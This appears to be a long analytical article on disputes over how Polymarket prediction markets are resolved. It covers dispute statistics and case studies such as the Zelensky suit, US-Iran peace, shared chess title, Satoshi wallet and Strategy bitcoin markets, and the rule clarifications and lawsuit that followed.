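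Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that sources that publish a number lead to the fewest disputes, and sources that require someone to interpret media coverage lead to the most. Traders disputed 1.64% of markets on whether a person or news outlet would mention a certain word, which fits this pattern. Box-office trackers fit it less well because they also publish numbers. They often publish estimates first and revise them later, which may give traders grounds for a dispute.

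Dispute rates also vary by subject. Wen and colleagues classified 31.5% of their disputed markets as sports, 20.4% as politics and 16.7% as crypto. In one count, Jia and colleagues found 357,359 sports markets but only 46,883 political ones. The figures come from different dates, but together they suggest that a political market is about five times as likely to be disputed as a sports market.

These differences overlap. A market about what a politician will say may have a vague source, complicated rules and unusually keen traders, and the raw dispute rates cannot show which of these matters. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore used the matched case-control design that epidemiologists use for rare diseases, which compares each patient with similar people who do not have the disease. This avoids following a whole population in which nearly everyone stays healthy.

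Mahrous and Di Pietro matched each of the 1,634 disputed markets with up to four undisputed markets on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source, for a total of 6,520 undisputed markets. They compared how the rules were written and expressed the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a dispute are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds are twice as high in one group as in another. Because disputes are rare, that is almost the same as twice the chance.

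The most stable difference was in how hard the rules were to read. Mahrous and Di Pietro measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the length of sentences and words. Each additional grade raised the odds of a dispute by 23% (95% confidence interval 14% to 34%). If the effect is the same at every level, rules that are five grades harder have about 2.8 times the odds of a dispute. But the formula does not measure ambiguity, so it would rate a short rule about whether someone wore a "suit" as easy to read even if the word is ambiguous. Complicated events may also need longer sentences and lead to more disputes for other reasons.

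Mahrous and Di Pietro studied sources in separate models because the matched markets all had the same type of source. Markets that named a source had 0.73 times the odds of a dispute of those that did not. Markets where the program found no source had 4.93 times the odds of those that used a mechanical feed, though the program may have missed a source in some of them.

Markets with a freely available source had 0.56 times the odds of a dispute of markets where the program found no source. For markets whose source was behind a paywall or otherwise restricted, the ratio was 0.18. This lower ratio may arise because restricted sources are harder for traders to check, and therefore to challenge, rather than because they are clearer.

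Markets with at least one clause for an unusual case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among these markets, though, those with fuller coverage of such cases had lower odds (odds ratio 0.25). Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that market authors add these clauses when they expect trouble, and that covering more cases then helps. This is plausible, but an extra clause could also create a new condition for traders to argue over. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because market authors choose the clauses with the event in mind.

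Such patterns can be misleading, as Mahrous and Di Pietro found when they studied trading volume. Within groups of related markets, vague phrases were associated with far higher volume, but the phrases came from standard text that appeared almost exclusively on each group's main market. When they compared only markets with the same structure, the estimated effect fell from 6.29 to 0.21 on a logarithmic scale and was no longer statistically significant.

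An experiment that randomly assigned different wording to similar markets would better test whether clearer rules prevent disputes. Repeating the analysis on other platforms would also help, since all of these figures come from Polymarket and other platforms have different markets and traders.

### Predicting disputes from the text

Two studies of whether disputes are predictable seem to disagree. Wen and colleagues asked four language models to identify disputed markets from the rules and dates of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones. The prompt included twelve examples, nine of them disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o, 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude identified about a third of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged a fifth of the others.

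Mahrous and Di Pietro did better with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features of each market, using only information available when the market opened. Their model had an AUC of 0.78, which means it gives a randomly chosen disputed market a higher risk score than a randomly chosen undisputed one 78% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

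The same model had an average precision of only 0.012. To calculate this, one ranks the markets from most to least risky, finds the share of markets that were disputed from the top of the list down to each disputed market, and averages those shares. A random order would give about 0.0031, so the model is roughly four times better than chance. Still, the riskiest 5% of the list would be about 26,500 markets, of which traders disputed about 450. Someone who reviewed them all would find that 98% went undisputed, and would miss nearly three quarters of all disputes.

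The two measures differ so much because disputes are rare. AUC compares one disputed market with one undisputed market, so it doesn't depend on how many undisputed markets there are, whereas precision falls as that number grows. This problem doesn't show up in Wen and colleagues' balanced set. If Claude had the same error rates on a platform where 0.31% of markets are disputed, only about 0.5% of the markets it flagged would be disputed.

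The choice of measure does not explain the whole difference. If the scores of disputed and undisputed markets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to about 71% accuracy on a balanced set, well above Claude's 57%. The statistical model was trained on more than a thousand disputes, while Claude had twelve examples, and the model could also use a market's topic, planned length and type of source. It may have learned which kinds of market attract disputes without learning to detect flaws in a particular rule.

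Wen and colleagues concluded that the wording of the rules is not decisive, and that disputes arise mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and delays in official confirmation. But their experiment tested only what four models could find in the text with a single prompt. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do better. Mahrous and Di Pietro's result for reading difficulty, which held after they matched markets by topic and source, suggests that the text contains at least some useful information.

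Their model may also do worse in practice than its AUC of 0.78 suggests, because they trained and tested it on markets from the same period. When they trained a similar model to predict trading volume and tested it on later markets, its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.58, largely because Polymarket had introduced new types of question.

Some disputes would be hard for any model to predict, because the rules seem clear until something unexpected happens. The word "live" in the market on Polymarket's American platform, for example, became a problem only after the limited launch.

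## Disputes over what the wording meant

The meaning of "live" was disputed because the word can describe either a limited or a full launch, and the rules did not specify which. Wording can fail in other ways too, and the table sorts the failures by type, with an example dispute for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague term | People use a word in more than one way, and the rules do not choose | Whether Volodymyr Zelensky wore a "suit" |
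| Title against rules | The title suggests one question, and the detailed conditions amount to another | A "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran |
| Missing case | Something happens that the author did not provide for | Two winners of one chess championship |
| Fact against source | The named source and the facts may give different answers | Coins leaving a wallet labelled as Satoshi Nakamoto's |

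A dispute can fit more than one row. "Permanent", for example, is also vague.

All four failures favour traders who study the rules over those who read only the title or the news. Suppose a share costs p dollars and the voters will decide in its favour with probability q. The buyer gains 1 − p if they do and loses p if they don't, so the expected gain is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, or q − p. A share at 20 cents is worth buying for anyone who puts its chances above 20%. But q depends on how the voters will read the rules, so a trader with the better reading can still lose.

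### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

Zelensky wore military clothes, even at formal events, to show solidarity with Ukrainian soldiers. In February 2025 a reporter chided him for it during a meeting with Donald Trump, and bets on his wardrobe became popular, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. One Polymarket contract would resolve to Yes if he "is photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30", according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. The outcome would depend on a "consensus of credible reporting", as Omelchenko noted in *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*. Polymarket did not define "suit".

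On June 24 Zelensky attended a NATO summit in The Hague wearing a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers that seemed to be of the same cloth as the jacket, but no tie. The jacket was less traditional in shape than a standard suit jacket. The BBC wrote that he had swapped military fatigues for a "black suit", and Bankless reported that dozens of outlets, including PBS and *The New York Times*, also called it a suit. A community-run Polymarket account posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night", according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

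The argument for Yes was that, under the rules, press reports decided whether Zelensky had worn a suit. Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, argued on Discord that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit". Strictly, the rules treated reporting as evidence of what Zelensky wore, not as the definition of a suit, but they offered no other way to decide.

Supporters of No pointed to the missing tie and the unusual jacket. They also had a precedent, because Zelensky had worn similar clothes in May, during an earlier market on the same question, and UMA's voters had settled that market as No. Another community member, bluelaminate, wrote, "Clearly nothing has changed".

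A menswear expert quoted in CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market* said he would call the outfit a suit in an article because that was the shortest description, but he accepted that most people would not recognise it as one. This helps explain how both sides could be sincere. Reporters may also have chosen the word for brevity, without meaning to settle whether the outfit was a suit. That weakens their articles as evidence about the clothes, but not by much as evidence of what credible reports said, and on the market's text alone Yes seems to have had the better case.

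Wen and colleagues found that traders challenged proposals to resolve the market as Yes and as No, and the UMA vote ended in No. By then the market had drawn $242 million in trading, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. That is about a quarter of the $972 million that Wen and colleagues counted across all disputed Polymarket markets up to October 2025. More than 57% of the suit market's volume, or about $138 million, came in the last six days, when the period for wearing a suit had ended and traders were betting on how the voters would decide.

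Experienced traders seem to have expected the precedent to matter. The price of Yes rose only from 3 cents to 19 cents after the summit, according to *Betting market in disarray over Zelensky suit that's also maybe not a*, a *Newsweek* report reposted by Crypto News. Someone who then bought 10,000 No shares at 81 cents would have paid $8,100 and collected $10,000. A trader who had bought Yes at 3 cents could also have made money by selling at 19, however the vote went. By the day of the final review, No had reached 98 cents.

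In a later dispute, two platforms handled much the same question differently. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show but did not audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while its rival Kalshi read its own terms more cautiously, according to *It's Not on the House* by the law firm Steptoe. Trading exceeded $47 million on Kalshi's market and $10 million on Polymarket's.

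### A "permanent" peace with talks still to come

On the weekend of June 13–14, 2026, the United States and Iran announced an agreement to end their war. By then, traders had traded more than $345 million in Polymarket contracts on whether and when the two countries would make peace, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The contracts differed only in their deadlines, and the dispute centred on the June 15 contract.

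Under the market's rules, an agreement counted as the "permanent peace deal" in the title if it stated outright that the fighting was over or would stop for good, or if it clearly pointed to a "lasting end to hostilities", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). An agreement could meet this test and leave Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later, although the title may suggest a treaty that settles everything the two sides fought over.

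Other conditions were harder to meet. The rules excluded explicitly temporary agreements, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. The June 15 contract also required both countries to sign officially, or both governments to announce publicly that they had signed, and reports of progress did not count.

Supporters of Yes could quote the memorandum, in which the two countries declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations". Trump had written on June 14 that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two sides had finalised a memorandum.

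Supporters of No quoted another passage, in which the countries promised to "reach a final agreement within 60 days". They argued that this agreement was temporary because a final one was still to come. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) also described the memorandum as an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. On June 17 Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". That remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he made it after the deadline and a country can threaten to break a permanent agreement too.

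The strongest argument for No was the signing date. Trump signed the memorandum in public on June 17, two days after the June 15 deadline. Omer Agniyahu, a trader who lost about $2,300, told Calcalist in *Was the Iran deal real?* that no signed document had appeared by the deadline. Calling a deal "complete" or "finalised" is also not quite the same as announcing that both sides have signed it. Someone who accepted that the memorandum was permanent could therefore still have answered No on the June 15 contract and Yes on the June 30 one.

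UMA's voters chose Yes. On June 17, while voting was still under way, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes. Agniyahu calculated that the seven largest of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the votes and all chose Yes. Those seven could not have decided the result alone, because an answer needs 65% of all staked tokens to win, and nearly all of the other votes were also for Yes. Ynetnews nonetheless concluded that seven people had effectively decided the result. The figures do not show whether voters thought the countries had signed in time or treated the announcements as close enough.

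Trading across all the deadlines eventually reached $478.91 million, including $177.37 million on the June 15 contract. In *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*, Chepkova (2026) took the case as a sign that complex events can be hard to settle as a simple yes or no. Another set of contracts, on a ceasefire between the same countries, had already led to a dispute in April after more than $170 million of trading, Bloomberg Law reported in *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026).

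Traders who read the rules closely could have lost heavily. Before the deal, CryptoSlate's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by…?* had warned that "headline diplomacy may not meet rules". A trader who acted on this warning would have waited for the announcement to push up the price of Yes, then bought No. No shares bought at 20 cents, for example, would have returned five times the stake if the voters had required a signature. One trader, whom Ynetnews calls B., already held No when the news broke and could have sold at a loss. He kept his shares because he trusted Polymarket not to let the market close as Yes, and lost 100,000 shekels.

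### Two champions and one payout

After seven games in the final of the 2024 World Blitz Championship, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi asked to share the title. Officials from FIDE, the international chess federation, agreed, "rewriting the rulebook on the spot" (Internet Chess Club, 2024). Nobody had shared an individual world chess title before.

Polymarket had a separate Yes/No contract for each leading player. The one for the American grandmaster Hans Niemann would resolve to Yes if he "wins the 2024 Open FIDE World Blitz Chess Championship" and to No otherwise, according to Struct's *Will Hans Niemann win the 2024 World Blitz Championship*. Another contract, with about $6 million of trading, covered a win by any player without a contract of their own.

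Polymarket had planned for a cancelled tournament. The contracts on named players would then pay No and the one on everyone else would pay Yes, as Struct's *Will another person win the 2024 World Blitz Championship* shows, so exactly one contract in the group would still pay Yes. Whoever wrote the rules seems to have copied some of the wording, because the contract on everyone else also covered the case where it became impossible for "this person" to win, although it concerned no particular person. These provisions did not cover a shared title.

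A fair reader could say that Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi had both won. FIDE's *World Blitz Championship* reported that they shared the title. The rules named Chess.com as the primary source, and its report, *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's*, counted the result as Carlsen's eighth world blitz title and Nepomniachtchi's first. The opposing argument is that "wins" means finishing ahead of everyone else, which neither man did, so every player's contract should have paid No.

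Polymarket's system allowed neither result. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) explains that in a market with several outcomes, exactly one must settle as true. It cites this championship as a case where that rule did not match the real event, though it wrongly says that the two men won different sections. An even split between the players would have kept the total payout at $1, but each contract had to settle as either true or false. Nepomniachtchi's contract fell to zero, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, so anyone who held Yes on him lost their whole stake, although he was world champion.

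The one-winner rule exists because traders rely on it when they combine contracts. Someone who buys Yes on every outcome for a total of 98 cents expects to collect $1 whoever wins. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made $40 million from these and related price inconsistencies in the year to April 2025.

A case missing from the rules gives traders little to exploit until it happens, but then a trader who knows how the system works has an advantage. Suppose that after the announcement, traders who expected Yes to pay out for both champions had pushed its price to 65 cents for Carlsen and 45 cents for Nepomniachtchi. No would then have cost about 35 and 55 cents. A trader who bought both No shares would have paid 90 cents and been certain to receive at least $1, whichever champion the voters preferred, because at most one player could settle as the winner.

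### When a label stands in for a fact

Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of bitcoin's unknown creator. Polymarket's 2026 market on whether Satoshi would move any bitcoin avoided the question of identity by relying on Arkham, a company that labels blockchain addresses with their likely owners. The market would resolve to Yes if "any wallet labeled as belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto" on Arkham's site showed an outgoing transfer or a swap by December 31, according to Struct's *Will Satoshi move any Bitcoin in 2026*. Under these rules, a transfer by a stranger whose wallet Arkham had mislabeled could settle the market as Yes, even though the title refers only to Satoshi's own actions.

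Arkham had given the label to about 22,000 addresses holding nearly 1.1 million bitcoin, relying on a pattern that the researcher Sergio Demian Lerner described in 2013. Early mining software left a changing number, the extra nonce, in each block, and Lerner used it to group blocks that apparently came from one miner. The method does not prove who owned the coins. BitMEX Research later estimated that the dominant miner of 2009 may have mined only about 700,000 bitcoin, and cautioned that the evidence linking this miner to Satoshi was limited.

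On December 5, 2026, somebody moved 50 bitcoin, worth a little over $2 million, from one of the labelled addresses. The coins had not moved since December 2009, as 채 reported in *블록 30,178 논란…카이로스 리서치 '패토시 집합에 없다', 아캄 라벨 흔들렸다* (2026). Arkham then said the owner was probably another early miner. Another 130 rewards of 50 bitcoin from 2009 and 2010 had moved since December 3, and 124 of those transfers looked alike. A developer at the blockchain explorer mempool.space also thought the address had been misclassified.

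The case for Yes is straightforward under the wording that Struct records, because a wallet with the label made a transfer during the stated period and the rules did not require the label to be correct. Supporters of No can reply that the label mattered only as a guide to Satoshi's activity, and that Arkham no longer endorses it.

By December 6 the rules contained another condition. A transfer does not count if Arkham removes the Satoshi label or identifies another entity as the source on its website or X account, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). This supports a No resolution but leaves room for argument, since Arkham referred only to a likely owner without naming one. The timing also matters, because adding the condition after the transfer would have taken value from people who had bought Yes on the original terms,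 while adding it earlier would have warned everyone.

As of December 6, the market was unsettled. Traders had challenged two proposals of Yes, and the question was in final review. If the voters decide that this transfer does not qualify, the correct answer is "too early" rather than No, because another labelled wallet could still move coins before the year ends.

A careful trader could have bought Yes long before December. Suppose a share cost 5 cents because most people thought Satoshi was dead or would never return. With 22,000 addresses labelled by inference, the trader might reasonably have put the chance that any of their owners would make a transfer at 8%, for an expected gain of 3 cents a share. The trader would still have risked Arkham correcting its labels or Polymarket adding to the rules.

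### How lawyers might read the same rules

Judges often start with the ordinary meaning of a text, roughly what a normal reader would understand by the words in context. They may also consider the text's purpose. If a contract is still ambiguous, they may choose the reading that is less favorable to the party that wrote it, a rule known as contra proferentem. Courts often apply this rule to insurance policies, because the insurer chose the words and the customer could not negotiate them.

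The table gives one plausible application of the first two methods to the four disputes.

| Contract | Ordinary meaning | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky wears a suit | Unclear, because reporters used the word for clothes that most people might not call a suit | Yes, if people wanted to know whether he would give up military dress | No |
| Permanent US-Iran deal by June 15 | Yes on the end of hostilities, but probably No on signing | No, if people wanted to know whether the conflict was settled | Yes |
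| Nepomniachtchi wins the World Blitz title | Yes, since he became champion | Yes, or half | No |
| Satoshi's wallets move bitcoin | Yes under the original rules, doubtful under the later ones | No, if the owner was another miner | Unsettled |

In all three settled cases, the result went against the purpose suggested here. These markets were unusually contentious, so they don't show how often this happens. One can also describe the purposes differently, and a trader might say, for example, that the suit market was always about tailoring.

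Purpose is harder to establish for a bet than for most contracts. Companies that sign a contract have usually negotiated it, and their letters and drafts may show what they wanted. Buyers of Yes and No never meet and share only the published text. This is a good reason to follow its wording, since people on both sides bought shares on those terms. But many traders also rely on the market's title, which Polymarket chose as well.

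The principle of reading ambiguous wording against its drafter doesn't work between traders, because neither side wrote the rules. The winner's money comes from a loser who is equally blameless for the wording. A court could apply the principle against Polymarket only by making the company bear the loss, and a UMA vote cannot do that.

Some contracts contain a partial substitute. Under the chess and Satoshi rules, the market pays No unless the Yes event occurs, which resembles a burden of proof. If voters applied this rule strictly, doubtful cases would go to No. The Iran vote suggests that they don't always apply it strictly, though they may have seen no doubt about the signing.

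There is little direct evidence of how UMA's voters reason. DL News quoted two community members from UMA's Discord, who may not have voted. Hamilton relied on the clause about credible reporting, while bluelaminate argued that the outfit was not a suit "per definition", an appeal to the word's meaning, and that the earlier ruling confirmed this. Neither appealed to the purpose of the market or argued that Polymarket should suffer for its vague drafting. The arguments that The Block and Ynetnews reported in the Iran dispute were also mainly about the conditions in the rules and whether the two governments had met them.

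The use of the May ruling looks most like legal practice, since common-law courts also follow earlier decisions. But those courts publish their reasons, so a later judge can tell which facts mattered and whether a new case differs in one of them. The May vote produced only the answer No, without reasons. If Zelensky had worn the same jacket with a tie in June, nobody could have told from that ruling whether the tie mattered.

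## Rules changed during trading, and what losers could do

When events expose a gap in a market's rules, Polymarket can fill it with a clarification while people are still trading. The clarification can matter as much to traders as the event itself. In June 2026, a two-sentence clarification cut the price of one outcome from 81 cents to almost nothing, and two of the traders who lost money sued.

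### The Strategy bitcoin market

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds large amounts of bitcoin, which its leader Michael Saylor had promised never to sell. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the company would sell any by various dates. *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (Cross, 2026) quotes the rules of the May contract, which would pay Yes "if MicroStrategy sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on May 31, and No otherwise. The main evidence was information from the company and blockchain data, with a consensus of credible reporting as the fallback.

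In late May a trader known as willo2 noticed that Strategy had moved about $30 million of bitcoin to a wallet at the exchange Coinbase. The transfer suggested a sale but did not prove one, and willo2 bought $5,000 of Yes shares. Between May 26 and May 31, Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million, its first sale since December 2022. The deadline passed without an announcement, and trading continued.

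Someone then proposed No before traders had noticed any filing, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026). On June 1 Strategy disclosed the sale in a Form 8-K, a report that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing covered the period up to 4 p.m. on May 31, almost eight hours before the market's deadline (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026). Within hours the price of Yes reached 81 cents. Willo2 reread the rules, bought heavily and became the largest holder of Yes.

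Later that day Polymarket posted its note, which said that neither the company, blockchain data nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's period. It added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes collapsed. Traders challenged the first proposal to resolve the market as No and then a second one, which sent the question to a UMA vote. On June 3, 98.6% of the voting power went to No, The Block reported. Willo2 put his loss at $500,000.

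The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports more than $60 million of trading in the market, while Cross reports $175.2 million, which may cover more than the May contract.

By the time of the vote, the contracts with June 30 and December 31 deadlines had already settled as Yes without a challenge, so nobody was seriously disputing that Strategy had sold bitcoin. But these settlements don't show which reading of the May rules was right, because both readings give the same answer for the later dates.

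| Deadline | If the date of the sale counts | If the date of confirmation counts | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31 | Yes | No | No |
| June 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the note explained the rules or changed them

In the original text, the deadline applied to the word "sells". The part about evidence named sources but set no date by which the evidence had to exist. 0xDinosaur, a trader who had paid about $35,000 for nearly 50,000 Yes shares, said publicly, "A sale date and a disclosure date are not the same thing." The rules named the company as a main source, and companies often report their actions only afterwards. Under the note, a sale at 11 p.m. on May 31 would have counted only if someone had confirmed it within the hour.

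Polymarket had previously taken the opposite position. In a 2025 dispute over whether a military strike had occurred, it said that information published after the deadline could still be used, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification*. Most participants then accepted this.

Some UMA holders defended No on Discord by pointing out that Strategy had announced the sale after the deadline. A better defence is that a market needs a cut-off for evidence so that it can end. Without one, no answer of No would be final, because a company might reveal a sale months later in its accounts. But this doesn't explain why the cut-off should be the same minute as the deadline for the sale. Strategy's filing came out the next day, before Polymarket had paid anyone. If Polymarket had accepted evidence until settlement, the market would still have ended and the filing would have counted.

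Some traders in the 2025 dispute favoured a stricter rule, under which voters judge each proposal on the evidence available when it was submitted. By that standard, the first proposal of No in the Strategy market was correct. But the market's outcome depended on the second proposal, which seems to have come after the filing.

On the text alone, Yes had a much stronger case, and the note added a condition. Galaxy Research, which analyses crypto markets, reached a similar view and recommended that platforms lock the criteria when they list a market. Locking them would have protected the buyers of Yes, but it would also leave voters without guidance when something unforeseen happens, such as two players sharing a chess title. Polymarket has occasionally promised to lock the criteria. The rules of a market on whether Joe Biden was senile barred clarifications, and Polymarket issued none when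 a dispute arose, according to Polymarket Guide.

The timing of a note also determines who loses money because of it. 0xDinosaur paid an average of about 70 cents a share, which suggests that he bought mostly after the filing. Whoever sold to him received that price for shares that were soon worthless. Willo2 suspected that Polymarket's insiders had planned this, but his only evidence was that the market had stayed open and the note had come late.

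Polymarket can reduce such losses by announcing in advance when it will post a note and by clearing the order book, which cancels all standing offers to buy and sell. Clearing the book prevents the first traders to read the note from profiting from offers that others have not had time to withdraw. But Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* says Polymarket generally does not clear the book when it posts a note after a challenge.

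### Who decided the Strategy market

UMA's written policy lets voters reject a clarification note. Kehlmann and Golow (2023), in *Bulletin Board*, introduced the system through which platforms publish these notes, and said that voters should decide whether a note removes ambiguity or changes the question, and ignore it if it changes the question. Their example is a market on whether Trump would win the 2024 election. A note explaining that "Trump" means Donald J. Trump is acceptable, but one telling voters to choose Yes whoever wins is not. Polymarket similarly bans changing a question's fundamental intent. Under both policies, voters in the Strategy market could disregard the note if they thought it had replaced a question about a sale with one about an announcement.

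Voters had little practice in rejecting clarifications. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) told them that they had the final say, but also that they had "never voted against a clarification", which it presented as a strength. It warned that people might argue against clarifications for personal gain. Later in the month it was published, voters went against Polymarket's clarification in the Ukraine minerals market. Polymarket Guide nonetheless describes following clarifications as standard practice and says other arguments are usually set aside.

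UMA's newer contracts leave the same question open. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) describes rule updates as "informational", so the code does not force anyone to follow them. But OpenZeppelin assumed that voters would apply each update immediately. The risk of slashing gives voters a reason to do so whenever they expect the others to.

In the Strategy market, Polymarket's note stated that nobody had confirmed the sale in time and that later confirmation did not count, which together implied No. This left voters little to decide except whether the note was valid. They could have ruled that it wasn't, and Polymarket could not have overridden them, according to The Defiant. Polymarket therefore made the initial decision, and voters could at most review it. As in the market on Trump and Xi, we can't tell from the votes whether they reviewed the decision or simply followed it.

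Polymarket's notes are often this direct. In a January 2025 dispute over whether TikTok had been banned in the United States, it wrote that a law banning the app had taken effect and that the market should therefore resolve to Yes. UMA's community can also influence Polymarket. According to Polymarket Guide, the community had broadly settled on No in the Zelensky suit market by the time Polymarket stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting.

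Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* (2025) describes a small team, with two public representatives, writing these notes for a platform that had listed more than 50,000 markets in a year. The team kept no public archive of its decisions, so traders could not easily check a new note against earlier ones. UMA's voters had relied heavily on precedent, even if most traders never saw it.

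The handbook also reports that in August 2025 Polymarket began publishing longer notes with sources and reasons. This was an improvement on votes without explanations, but the Strategy note did not explain why confirmation had to arrive by the deadline.

Polymarket also has a commercial interest in how it words a clarification. When a congressional committee subpoenaed Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, for an interview in prison, traders disagreed over whether this would count as testifying before Congress. *Polymarket Guide* says the company deliberately left the point open to keep the market going, but the guide gives no direct evidence of that motive. Polymarket's rival Kalshi has the same problem, since it also adds notes at its own discretion, according to its *Additional Details*.

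### The vote that Polymarket rejected

In 2024 Polymarket disagreed with UMA's voters after they had voted. That June, Pirate Wires reported that Donald Trump was launching a crypto token called DJT, and that his son Barron was leading the project. Polymarket traders could bet on whether "a preponderance of evidence" suggested that Barron had been involved in creating the token. They bet more than $1 million, and the price of Yes peaked at 60 cents on June 20, according to DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*.

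Preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard of proof in American civil cases, requires a claim to be more likely true than false. This is much less demanding than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A voter should therefore have chosen Yes if they thought there was a 55% chance that Barron had been involved, and No if they thought the chances were exactly even. The main difficulty was deciding how far to trust a witness, which the standard does not cover.

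Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive who said he had helped create the token, claimed that Barron held most of the supply. He also published a screenshot of messages with someone called "BT", who asked whether there was a tax on the coin. Mike Solana, the editor of Pirate Wires, said he was as sure as he could be that Barron was involved. Neither man produced a document that settled the matter, and Trump's spokespeople did not comment. One person on UMA's Discord accepted that the main figures had been in contact with Barron but saw no proof that he had helped create the token, which was the question in the contract.

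On June 24 the voters overwhelmingly chose No, based on the evidence available the day before. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, defended them as honest and said they had found No "the least bad answer in a difficult situation". This leaves unclear whether they applied the standard correctly. A voter who distrusted Shkreli and Solana could properly choose No, but one who thought Barron was probably involved and chose No because the evidence was ambiguous was asking for more proof than the rules required.

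Polymarket publicly objected two days later and promised a "near-term solution" to protect the integrity of the market and its prices. DL News reported no details of the solution and could not determine why the company disagreed. Solana, who also attacked the verdict, was chief marketing officer at Founders Fund, one of Polymarket's investors.

It is also uncertain whether holders of Yes received any money. Polymarket Guide said in 2025 that neither Polymarket nor UMA had ever refunded a disputed proposal, which suggests that the holders received nothing. But that statement may not cover voluntary payments by Polymarket.

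### Refunds, the lawsuit and the regulator

Traders who lose a UMA vote have little recourse on the platform. *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026) quotes Polymarket's terms of use, which state that the company "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts". Polymarket refused refunds after the Ukraine minerals vote and again after the NASCAR dispute in July 2025. According to Polymarket Guide, one trader supported the NASCAR refusal because a single refund would lead others to expect the same. Refunds would also be expensive, because Polymarket has to pay them from its own funds once the winners have redeemed their tokens.

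On July 3, 2026, William Wood and Thomas Bush, who held Yes in the Strategy market, filed a complaint in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) and The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) describe the claims. The defendants include the two companies behind Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan, and its marketing chief at the time, Matthew Modabber.

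| Claim | What it amounts to in this case |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Polymarket promised $1 a share if Strategy sold by May 31, and did not pay |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Even if Polymarket could add notes, it used that power unfairly |
| Unjust enrichment, and money had and received | Polymarket has money that in fairness belongs to holders of Yes |
| Deceptive practices and false advertising | Polymarket advertised settlement by rules fixed in advance, then changed them |

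Wood and Bush want the $1 a share, restitution, triple damages and a court order against Polymarket, among other things. They argue in their complaint that if the company can add a confirmation deadline to such an objective market, its promise of predefined rules is "materially misleading".

Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant reported the case, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a formal defence or a ruling by early December 2026. In its defence, the company could cite its terms of use, its published practice of issuing clarifications, and the vote. It can say that it did not make the decision if independent voters settled the market. Wood and Bush can reply that Polymarket's own note, the subject of their complaint, left the voters only one answer. A court may therefore have to decide how much freedom UMA's voters had.

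The good-faith claim looks the most promising because it could succeed even if the court finds that Polymarket had the power to add notes. The enrichment claims look harder to prove because the payout went to the holders of No.

Polymarket fired Modabber in October over an unrelated matter, staged marketing materials, according to Prediction News' *Polymarket fires CMO Modabber after internal probe into staged marketing materials* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, is investigating the staged marketing.

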